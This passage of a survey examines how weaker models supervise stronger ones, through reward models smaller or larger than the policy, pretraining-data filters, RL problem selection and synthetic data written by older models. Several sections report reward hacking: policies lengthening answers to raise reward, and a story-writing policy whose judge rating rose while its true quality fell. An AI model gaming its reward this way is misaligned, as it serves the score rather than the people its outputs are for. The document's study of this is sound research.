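### Reward models at least as large as the policy

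Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a more recent case of a policy exploiting answer length. Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard depended heavily on whether the grading corrected for style. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model, which also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark. Code results differed by less than 1%.

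Training against the 7B reward model was unstable, but Nvidia found two ways to keep it going longer. Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers extended the usable run from 350 steps to 550. Squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 extended it to 950. The last 400 steps don't seem worthwhile, though. ArenaHard rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8 and AIME25 fell from 53.2 to 51.2. A run with the 72B reward model, on a different 8B policy, did about as well without these measures.

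Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9B policy from the GLM family against 9B and 32B reward models. The table gives their PPO results with 4 or 16 answers sampled per prompt. The average covers five benchmarks, including MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | | 48.2 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
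| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model helped with reasoning, but its lead in average score halved when the policy wrote more answers. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat quality, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the preference data.

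These comparisons show that a reward model larger than the policy can be useful, but not what happens when the reward model is smaller, as it was for InstructGPT and Apertus.

### Reward models smaller than the policy

Hou and colleagues kept a 32B reward model and enlarged the policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The reward model still improved the largest policy, which was about six times its size, but the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, which suggests that the smaller reward model's size did not cause the drop. Large policies probably have less left to gain from this kind of training.

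Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of reward models in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with PPO and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | | 64.49 | 71.07 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7B | 64.29 | 64.99 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20B | 65.25 | 66.68 |
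| Skywork-Reward | 8B | 66.08 | 68.77 |
| Skywork-Reward | 27B | 66.64 | 69.15 |
| WorldPM | 72B | 67.15 | 69.05 |
| POLAR | 1.8B | 68.55 | 73.67 |
| POLAR | 7B | 70.47 | 73.59 |

Roughly tripling the reward model's size within the InternLM2 or Skywork family added a point or less. Switching from the 7B InternLM2 model to the 8B Skywork model added 1.8 points, so how a reward model was made mattered more here than its size.

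POLAR is the team's own design, and size alone does not explain its lead. It learns from a large body of text to tell whether two answers came from the same model, and during PPO it scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A person or a strong language model can supply the reference, so some of the supervision may come from a stronger source than the reward model. But finetuning the policy directly on the references gave an average of only 65.82, so the policy needed more than the references.

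The knowledge scores are relevant to Meta's concern that a reward model that lacks a fact will reward answers that confidently make one up. All five conventional reward models lowered the policy's knowledge score, including the 72B model, which is more than twice the size of the policy. The 7B model lowered it most. Both POLAR models raised the score, perhaps because the reference answer supplied facts they lacked.

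The same paper contains a cleaner test of size. Dou and colleagues trained reward models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters in three ways and used each to train an 8B policy that started at 56.49:

| Type of reward model | 1.8B | 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.60 | 59.73 | 2.13 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 | 1.31 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 | 0.58 |

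The conventional 1.8B reward model produced about a third of the improvement that the 7B model did. Better information and better pretraining narrowed the difference, though not for every policy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two POLAR models still ended 3.6 points apart.

Written criteria can also help a small judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models judged medical answers either with a single overall rating or against a list of specific criteria. Policies trained on overall ratings scored between 0.220 and 0.254, depending on the judge, and those trained with criteria scored between 0.250 and 0.279. The gain was largest with the 7B judge, whose policy went from the lowest score to nearly matching those trained with larger judges.

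Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scored answers against criteria using judges both smaller and larger than the policy, a 4B Qwen3 base model answering science questions. Each judge was a probe, a linear classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen language model, trained to predict whether GPT-4o would consider a criterion met. GPT-4o graded the results. The table reports agreement as macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally.

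| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The best judge, a 1.7B probe, had less than half the policy's parameters. It also beat an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the 8B judge scored 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long as with the probe. For the training runs, however, Xie and colleagues fitted the probe to 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, at a cost of about $2.43. The experiment covers one policy and one training recipe.

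Results for creative writing are less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies using judges that chose the better of two stories. They used judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters to train a 4B policy, and a 4B judge to train policies of 0.6B to 8B. A 32B model trained on Reddit votes provided the reference Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

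An 8B policy with a 4B judge reached 1645, averaged over its five best checkpoints, while a 4B policy with an 8B judge reached 1513. Giving the policy the larger share of the 12 billion parameters worked better, which repeats the 2021 verifier result in a training loop. But this held only for judges that gave their verdict immediately. When the judges reasoned first, the 8B policy reached 1402 and the 4B policy reached 1488. Larger judges also kept improving the 4B policy, which reached 1630 with the 14B judge that answered immediately.

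The reasoning judges were easier to exploit. With a 4B judge, the 4B policy's reference rating peaked around step 320 of about 460, and the 8B policy's peaked around step 130. After its peak, the 4B policy's reference rating fell from 803 to 501 while its rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies do not over-optimise sooner, but they measured optimisation by KL divergence rather than training steps, so the 8B policy's early peak may not contradict their finding.

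The reference ratings also warrant caution. When a 4B judge that answered immediately trained a 4B policy, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had no human readers rate the results, so it is unclear how much the writing improved.

A reward model may also need to reach a minimum size to be useful for a given task. In *RANGER* (2026), language models scored the steps of an agent that retrieves information from graphs. Training with an 8B scorer produced an agent worse than the baseline, a 24B scorer produced a much better one, and a 128B scorer added little further improvement. The 8B scorer also scored most leniently, which gives a policy more opportunities to earn undeserved reward.

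### Accuracy and the spread of scores

In the science experiment, each larger judge agreed more closely with GPT-4o, but the policy's score fell when the judge was larger than 1.7B parameters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks the answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are, which the paper calls reward variance.

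Suppose a policy writes four answers, and A is truly better than B, B than C, and C than D. Two reward models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.1 |

When an algorithm compares each score with the average, answer A is 0.03 above average under the cautious model and 0.40 above under the bold one. The bold model wrongly ranks C above B, but it pushes the policy towards A about 13 times as hard. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time to gain a given amount of reward scales as the variance to the power −1/3. The cautious model's variance is 200 times lower here, so its minimum time is nearly six times longer.

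One experiment trained a 2.8B policy and used the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy more slowly than a learned reward model with 66% accuracy on the policy's own answers and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, this advantage can reverse as the policy begins to exploit the learned model's errors.

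Xie and colleagues found that their larger probes gave the policy's answers scores bunched near the end of the scale, leaving little difference within each group. GRPO, the algorithm they used, divides by the spread of scores within each group, so it can correct for compressed scores, but a group whose scores are all equal provides no training signal. Larger judges do not always bunch their scores. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 235B judge produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed than a 32B judge did, although policies trained with the 32B judge were still competitive.

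The spread of rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified kind of policy and observed it with Pythia and Llama models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports something similar for an 8B policy. PPO results were nearly the same for all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark, but dropped significantly when the reward model had a different starting model from the policy. That lends some support to Meta's decision to build Llama 2's reward models from its chat models, though because of their shared origin rather than their size.

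Accuracy matters more when a reward model is used only to select answers. If a policy generates several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the choice. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting.

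## How do small models choose the training data of large ones?

Developers routinely use a model with a tiny fraction of the student's parameters to choose the web pages the student trains on. The small model scores text that people wrote, so it doesn't need to be able to write equally good text itself. In published experiments, this filtering adds several points on academic benchmarks, though mostly for small students, and it also narrows the range of topics in the training data. In reinforcement learning, a weaker model can select the problems a stronger one trains on.

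### Building a quality classifier

To build a quality classifier, a developer gathers examples of good text and trains a small model to tell them from ordinary web pages. The small model then scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps those above some threshold.

OpenAI used a very simple model to filter GPT-3's training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It learned from good examples and ordinary ones. The good examples came from books, Wikipedia and WebText, a set of pages that OpenAI had gathered by following links. The ordinary examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

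OpenAI replaced the fixed threshold with a lottery. It kept a page if

random draw from a Pareto distribution (α = 9) > 1 − score

In OpenAI's version of the distribution, the chance of drawing a number above x is (1 + x)^−9, so a page is kept with probability (2 − score)^−9. A page that scores 1 is always kept. At 0.9 the chance is 42%, at 0.5 it is 2.6%, and at 0 it is one in 512. The random draw let in a few pages unlike any of the good examples. Filtering cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, which supplied 60% of the training mix for a model with 175 billion parameters.

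Meta's first LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, were trained on web pages that had passed two filters, each using a small model. For one filter, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used a linear classifier to separate pages cited as references in Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded those it did not classify as references. The other filter came from *CCNet* (2019), a pipeline for cleaning web text. It used an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia to predict each word from the few words before it. If this model assigned a page a low probability, the page counted as unlike Wikipedia and therefore as poor quality.

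For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta also used examples labeled by an earlier model. It wrote a description of the quality it wanted and had the chat version of Llama 2 decide whether sample pages met it. Meta then trained DistilRoBERTa, a small text classifier, on those decisions and used it to score web pages. It built similar classifiers to find pages containing code and mathematical reasoning. Llama 2 was smaller and a generation older than the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and DistilRoBERTa was far smaller than either. Meta compared several filter configurations but did not publish the results, so the benefit to the 405B model is unknown.

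### Labels from a large model, scores from a small one

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the two-step design in enough detail to copy, and many developers have done so. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Its instructions focused on school-level knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

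The team then trained a small model to reproduce the grades, using 410,000 of the pages for training and the other 50,000 for testing. The model consisted of a frozen embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression that turns those numbers into a grade. At a threshold of 3, its F1 score (which falls when the model wrongly keeps or drops pages) was 82%. Applying this threshold to the 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb dataset left 1.3 trillion, about 9%, which became FineWeb-Edu.

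The reason for the second model is cost. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the 70B model would have needed

2 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 2.1 × 10^24 operations

At 400 trillion operations per second, a rate that H100s reach in large training runs, the large model would need about 1.5 million H100 hours, roughly 240 times as many as the small one. Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 hour at $2, so the small model's work costs $12,000 and the large model's would cost $2.9 million, slightly more than the $2.75 million they give for training Olmo 3 Think 32B. The gap would narrow if the large model, like the small one, read at most 512 tokens of each page.

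Some developers use a scorer that needs even less computation. FastText, a program released in 2016, represents a page by averaging vectors for its words and short phrases, then applies a linear classifier. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) uses vectors of 256 numbers and phrases of at most three words, so its classifier cannot track an argument across sentences. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on models for phones and other small devices, fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no graphics chips.

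To test the filter, the FineWeb team trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, once from FineWeb and once from FineWeb-Edu:

| Training data | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 33% | 46% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 37% | 57% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% and the gain of 4 points is larger than it looks. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset on this benchmark, needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score.

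The student in this experiment was about 16 times the size of the scorer but one-fortieth the size of the labeller. The result shows that a small model can pass on a large model's judgement with little compute. It doesn't show what happens when the scorer and the labeller are both weaker than the student, as with Llama 3 405B.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

The FineWeb-Edu design has been the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024, according to *propella-1* (2026), which proposes a replacement with 18 separate properties. The recipe changes little from one project to the next. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a set of Portuguese models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B graded 700,000 documents and lightweight classifiers learned to predict the grades. *From Data to Device* (2026) used Mistral Small 24B as the labeller for a German model with 2.7 billion parameters. Dropping the lowest-scoring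 pages made no difference to that model, but a stricter threshold produced a measurable gain.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) adds a human check. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the sample, and each batch entered the training set only if more than 95% of its labels matched those of human annotators. A scorer built on Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 600,000 of these examples. In a small test, 80 billion tokens chosen by the scorer gave better results than the original 100 billion, with half the training steps. The student model is also lightweight, so the scorer may not have been much smaller.

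The chain can also include a third model. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, first trained fastText on about 6,000 documents that a large model had graded, but it matched only 54% of the grades. BERT, a larger classifier, matched 70.7% but could process only about 96 documents a second. The paper then trained a new fastText model on some 480,000 of BERT's keep-or-discard decisions. This model agreed with BERT on 94.4% of new documents, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 54%, because keeping or discarding is an easier task than choosing among six grades. It processed about 8,880 documents a second. At those rates, BERT would take more than three years to process the 9.7 billion web pages in Olmo 3's pool, and fastText would take 13 days.

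Olmo 3, whose larger version has 32 billion parameters, relied on fastText to choose training data. Ettinger and colleagues followed a recipe from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which uses answers to instructions and explanations from a Reddit forum as the good examples, instead of encyclopedia articles. They added two collections of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's models wrote much of this material, so fastText's standard came partly from stronger systems.

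The team used the scores to decide both which pages to keep and how often to repeat them in training. A second fastText classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics, and the team divided each topic into 20 quality tiers and set a repetition rate for each tier. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are left out and the top 5% appear seven times. In tests with a limited supply of text, repeating the best pages worked better than using every page above a threshold once.

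The team used even smaller language models to set the balance between topics. It trained a swarm of models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicted performance from the proportions. The resulting mixture contained much more science and software text than the web does. When the team tried it on 1B models, performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks and held steady or improved on the rest. The small models influenced the 32B model only through their benchmark results and did not read or score any pages for it.

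| Student | Source of the standard | Model that scored the pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | WebText, Wikipedia, books | Logistic regression |
| LLaMA, 65B | Wikipedia and its references | N-gram model, linear classifier |
| Llama 3, 405B | Llama 2's labels, among others | DistilRoBERTa |
| FineWeb-Edu test model, 1.71B | Llama 3 70B's labels | Embedding model, 110M |
| Olmo 3, 32B | Instruction answers, explanations, chats | fastText |
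| Youtu-LLM | DeepSeek-R1's labels, checked by people | Qwen3-1.7B |

### Long documents and a compression program

A more capable filter does not always select better data. To teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents, Ettinger and colleagues needed scientific papers and reports in which later passages depend on earlier ones. They tried to find such documents by running a method called LongPpl with Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Gemma predicted each token twice, once with 4,000 tokens of context and once with 128,000. A token counted as a key token if the longer context made it much easier to predict.

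The team measured what fraction of a document's tokens were key tokens and how widely those tokens were spread. It tried removing the 20% of documents with the lowest values, and also both the top and bottom 20%. None of these filters beat the simple rule of removing the 20% of text that gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, compresses most and the 20% it compresses least.

The rule may work because highly compressible text is repetitive, and text that barely compresses is often a jumble of symbols or numbers. The comparison covers one reference model and one definition of a key token, so it doesn't rule out a better filter of the same kind. But the team had no reason to use a 4B model's predictions when free compression software did at least as well.

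### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Developers also need to select problems when a program can check the answers. Under GRPO, a problem that the policy always solves or always fails provides no training signal. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7B model barely improved when it trained on a full set of mathematics problems. Its rewards rose significantly once it trained only on those it had solved between one and four times in eight attempts. That filter used the model's own success rate, so teacher and student were equally strong.

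Mistral, a French developer, used other models to estimate the difficulty of problems. *Magistral* (2025) starts from 699,000 mathematics problems, of which 501,000 were complete and had answers that a program could check. An older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped those the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24B model on the rest by reinforcement learning. That model attempted the entire original set, also 16 times per problem, and Mistral again removed the easiest and the unsolved problems, which left 38,000.

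The 24B model was used only as a grader. It was presumably smaller than the main student, Magistral Medium, since Mistral's 24B models belong to its Small line. The rewards came from programs that checked the answers, not from the grader.

Mistral argues that one pass with Mistral Large 2 would have discarded many hard but solvable problems, though it reports no experiment without the second pass. Arithmetic supports this concern, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all 16 attempts with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%. The filter also always discards problems the grader can never solve, even if the student could sometimes solve them. A weak grader therefore limits how hard the student's training problems can be, so Mistral trained a better grader.

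Mistral also used the grader to check the reference solutions. When most of the grader's attempts at a problem agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, Mistral assumed the reference was probably wrong and removed the problem.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) filters training problems by comparing the success rates of a strong and a weak model. In mathematics, it removes a problem if the strong model succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts and leads the weak model by no more than 6 successes in 16 attempts. For example, it removes a problem that the strong model solves 14 times and the weak one 10 times. In science, where automatic checking is less reliable, it removes every problem on which the strong model leads by less than 50 percentage points. The weak model is mainly used to identify problems that are too easy,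 which it does better because it is weak.

### Why so weak a judge is enough

A quality classifier ranks text that others wrote but doesn't supply the target answer. The student learns to predict the author's next word on each selected page, so the classifier's own abilities don't affect what the student learns from that page. For example, a logistic regression can select a good explanation of photosynthesis for GPT-3 to train on without containing any representation of photosynthesis.

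A small classifier's mistakes also do fairly little harm. A bad page that gets through does no more harm than it would have done without a filter. Suppose that 20% of a crawl is good, and a classifier keeps 80% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones. The good share of what remains rises to 67%, even though the classifier discards a fifth of the good pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that classifiers help by removing poor text, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the good examples they learned from. Choosing training data may therefore be easier than it sounds, because recognising spam and broken pages takes much less ability than recognising excellent text.

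In *DataComp-LM*, fastText beat every other model-based filter tested at selecting training data for models of about a billion parameters. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a report on another web dataset, those filters included one that asked a large language model whether each document would be helpful. Choosing good examples to train the filter seems to matter more than using a more sophisticated model.

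Selection also avoids the worst form of reward hacking, because the web pages are already written when the classifier scores them, whereas a policy in training adjusts its answers to raise its score. The classifier's blind spots can still distort the selection, and people who write for the web could learn to exploit them.

### Narrow topics and flattering style

Random errors mostly cancel out over billions of pages, but systematic ones don't. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code than models trained on FineWeb, but generally worse at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit and African American English on Twitter. *propella-1* warns that legal analysis and technical specifications can also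 get low educational scores despite the reasoning they contain.

Earlier filters had this problem too. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a public training dataset, uses a fastText version of GPT-3's classifier. GPT-3's setting of α = 9 would have kept 6% of its pages, so the developers chose α = 3, which kept 24%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) then tested increasingly strict versions of such a filter. Text resembling books and medical abstracts disappeared first, and scores on related benchmarks fell later. Past some point, stricter filtering made the model worse, much as training a policy too far against a small reward model makes the policy worse.

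Style can also affect a classifier's quality scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Two Nvidia classifiers built on the same embedding model were affected more on average. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Part of the increase may be deserved, because clearer presentation can make a page more educational, but a filter meant to judge content should depend less on style.

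Some of the small model's errors come from the large model that supplied its labels. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 pages by the same criteria as Llama 3.1 70B, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference on typical pages could be smaller. Still, a small model that closely reproduces its labeller's scores will also score pages higher than people would. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that a classifier trained on a set of instruction data had another unintended bias, giving higher scores to shorter texts.

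Benchmark gains also need some caution because educational classifiers may favor text that looks like an exam, including leaked benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, compares four classifiers and argues that the *DataComp-LM* classifier increases the share of leaked questions in the data. The Olmo 3 team used a similar classifier but removed benchmark questions from the midtraining data, the 100 billion tokens that follow the main pretraining run. Ettinger and colleagues found that leaks inflated some scores and not others, so contamination may explain some of the published gains but not all of them.

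Strict filters can also leave a large model short of text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, note that FineWeb-Edu and the *DataComp-LM* dataset discard about 90% of their pages, which is a problem for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, so that a page could still get in if one classifier undervalued it, and had a language model rephrase some of the text. An 8B model trained on a trillion tokens of their best data scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on the *DataComp-LM* data. The gain reflects all their changes together, including the rephrasing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* adds that the best threshold depends on the computing budget, so a cut-off tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

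### Does selection count as supervision?

The case for the name is easiest to see in the training objective. With a quality classifier, the student minimises

loss = sum over pages of weight × (−log probability of the page under the student)

The classifier sets each page's weight in the training data, which is 0 or 1 for FineWeb-Edu and ranges from 0 to 7 for Olmo 3's web pages. Basic reinforcement learning has nearly the same form, except that the policy writes the text and the reward model helps set the weights, which can be negative. If a reward model that picks the best of several answers counts as a teacher, then a classifier that picks the best of several pages probably should too.

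The argument against calling the classifier a teacher is that the student never tries to predict the classifier's verdicts. The student gets at most one bit of information from each decision to keep or discard a page, compared with hundreds of words from the page's author. On this view, the authors teach the student, and the classifier chooses what it reads. In the two-step design, moreover, a labeller stronger than the student often sets the standard for which pages to keep.

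Data selection is weak-to-strong supervision in the broad sense, because a weaker model's scores change what the stronger one learns. But it provides little evidence about weak-to-strong generalization. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares a student with its teacher on the same task, and a fastText classifier cannot answer MMLU questions. Magistral's check of the answer key is closer to the OpenAI experiment, because it used a weaker model's own answers to decide which reference solutions to trust.

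## Do older models write training data for their successors?

Older models write training data for their successors, sometimes on a very large scale. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models extracted or wrote trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training text, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the first reasoning examples for Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter flagship. The Allen Institute, Meta and DeepSeek have described similar methods. To limit errors, these developers usually rely on something besides the model that writes the data, such as a program that checks answers, a human annotator or a source document.

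### Qwen3's pretraining text

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 36 trillion tokens, twice the size of Qwen2.5's. Part of the increase came from PDF files. Alibaba finetuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to extract their text, and used Qwen2.5 to clean up the result. Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder also wrote new material in dozens of subjects, including textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code snippets.

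Alibaba reports "trillions" of tokens each of extracted text and newly written text. If that means at least two trillion of each, and all of it went into training, older models produced at least a ninth of the corpus. Only the newly written text is a clear case of a model writing for its successor. Humans wrote the text in the PDFs, and it makes little sense to call Qwen2.5-VL weaker than Qwen3's text models at extracting it, because those models cannot read images.

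Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to choose and mix the data. Synthetic text made up a larger share of the second pretraining stage, which covered about 5 trillion tokens, than of the first.

The Qwen2.5 models that wrote synthetic text for Qwen3 came from an earlier, weaker generation, but Alibaba doesn't give their sizes. The Qwen2.5 family included a 72B model and Qwen2.5-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 271 billion parameters, more than the Qwen3 flagship has. The base versions of those two models scored 62.1 and 62.8 on MATH, and the flagship's base model scored 71.8. The synthetic text may have contributed to the gain, but so may the larger corpus and the newer architecture.

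### How capable does the writer need to be?

A controlled experiment suggests that a small model is enough to write some kinds of pretraining text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 models to rewrite educational web pages as mathematical word problems with worked solutions. They then trained models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The table gives the average score on 12 benchmarks for each combination of trained model and Gemma model.

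| Writer | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 11.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1B | 12.1 | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 4B | 11.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| 12B | 11.5 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| 27B | 11.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

Of the writer models, the 270M one gave every student its worst result, but above 1B parameters the writer's size made no consistent difference. Rewriting the pages did help, as a 1.2B student trained only on the originals scored 11.8.

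The 1B writer was smaller than the 6.2B student but not necessarily weaker, because the student's training was very short. Rewriting is also easier than writing from memory, since the page supplies the facts. Harder instructions required a larger writer. When the prompt asked the writer to analyse the page and plan before rewriting it, the score was 14.6 with a 4B writer and 13.7 with a 1B writer.

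### The first reasoning examples for Qwen3's flagship

Qwen3's flagship learned to write out long reasoning in two stages. A short round of supervised finetuning, known as a cold start, taught it the general pattern, and reinforcement learning then improved its results. The cold-start answers came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model:

1. Alibaba collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or test cases.
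2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed problems that were hard to check, along with those it could solve without step-by-step reasoning.
3. QwQ-32B wrote several answers to each remaining problem. If it failed every time, human annotators assessed its answers.
4. Alibaba discarded answers that were wrong, very repetitive or apparently guessed. It also removed those whose summary contradicted the reasoning, those that mixed languages or styles inappropriately, and those that looked too much like validation questions.
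5. The flagship trained on a selected subset of what remained.

Alibaba doesn't give the size of that subset, but says it is best to use few examples and few training steps at this stage.

QwQ-32B is weaker than the flagship by generation and total size, although it uses more parameters per token (32 billion versus 22 billion). The finished flagship scores higher on 21 of the report's 23 benchmarks, ties on one and trails by half a point on the other.

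Imitation alone did not give the flagship its lead over its teacher, QwQ-32B. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, QwQ-32B scores 79.5. The flagship scored 70.1 when reinforcement learning began, about nine points below its teacher, and 85.1 after 170 steps of training on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. The imitation stage, or cold start, was deliberately brief, so these figures don't show how far the flagship could have gone by imitating QwQ-32B for longer.

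In the next stage, the flagship wrote its own reasoning examples, so teacher and student were equally strong. The last stage again used an older-generation model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score some of the flagship's answers against reference answers.

### Strong-to-weak distillation

As Lambert notes, only Qwen3's two largest models, the 235B flagship and a 32B model, followed this recipe. The six smaller ones, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from those two in what Alibaba calls "strong-to-weak distillation". They first learned to imitate answers from larger models. Then, in on-policy distillation, the small model wrote an answer and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the larger model's. This took a tenth of the GPU time of the full recipe and gave better results.

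The two largest models could teach through on-policy distillation because they were stronger than their students. This method reaches its lowest loss when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, so a student that closely followed a weaker teacher would also learn the teacher's mistakes. Alibaba instead trained the flagship on a small set of filtered answers from the weaker QwQ-32B, then let the flagship improve through trial and error.

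### Writing tasks about documents too long to read

An older model can also write training data for tasks that it cannot do itself. The Allen Institute wanted Olmo 3 to handle documents of up to 65,536 tokens, eight times its previous limit, but had no long-context model of its own to write the exercises. Ettinger and colleagues call this a bootstrap problem. They solved it by having software find the relevant parts of each document.

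The software divided a document into two to eight sections and picked out the most characteristic noun phrases in each. For each phrase, it collected eight short passages from the section. OLMo 2 Instruct 32B wrote exercises from this material. Some involved counting how many times each of five common words occurred in a section. Others combined the information from a phrase's passages in one of 12 formats, such as a school quiz, a debate or a dialogue between a professor and a student. The team inserted the exercises at random points in the document, and Olmo 3 trained on the whole text.

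The team tried several open and closed models, but OLMo 2 wrote all of these exercises. It has as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model but belongs to an earlier generation. Documents with inserted exercises made up 16% of the long-context training data, or about 8 billion tokens for the 7B student and 16 billion for the 32B student. Most of those tokens were probably the documents' own text. Ettinger and colleagues describe filters for the documents but none for the exercises.

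Adding the exercises gave better results on RULER, a long-context benchmark, than training on the documents alone. RULER includes counting tasks, so part of the gain may come from training on tasks similar to the test. For reasoning, the team used stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to generate new examples.

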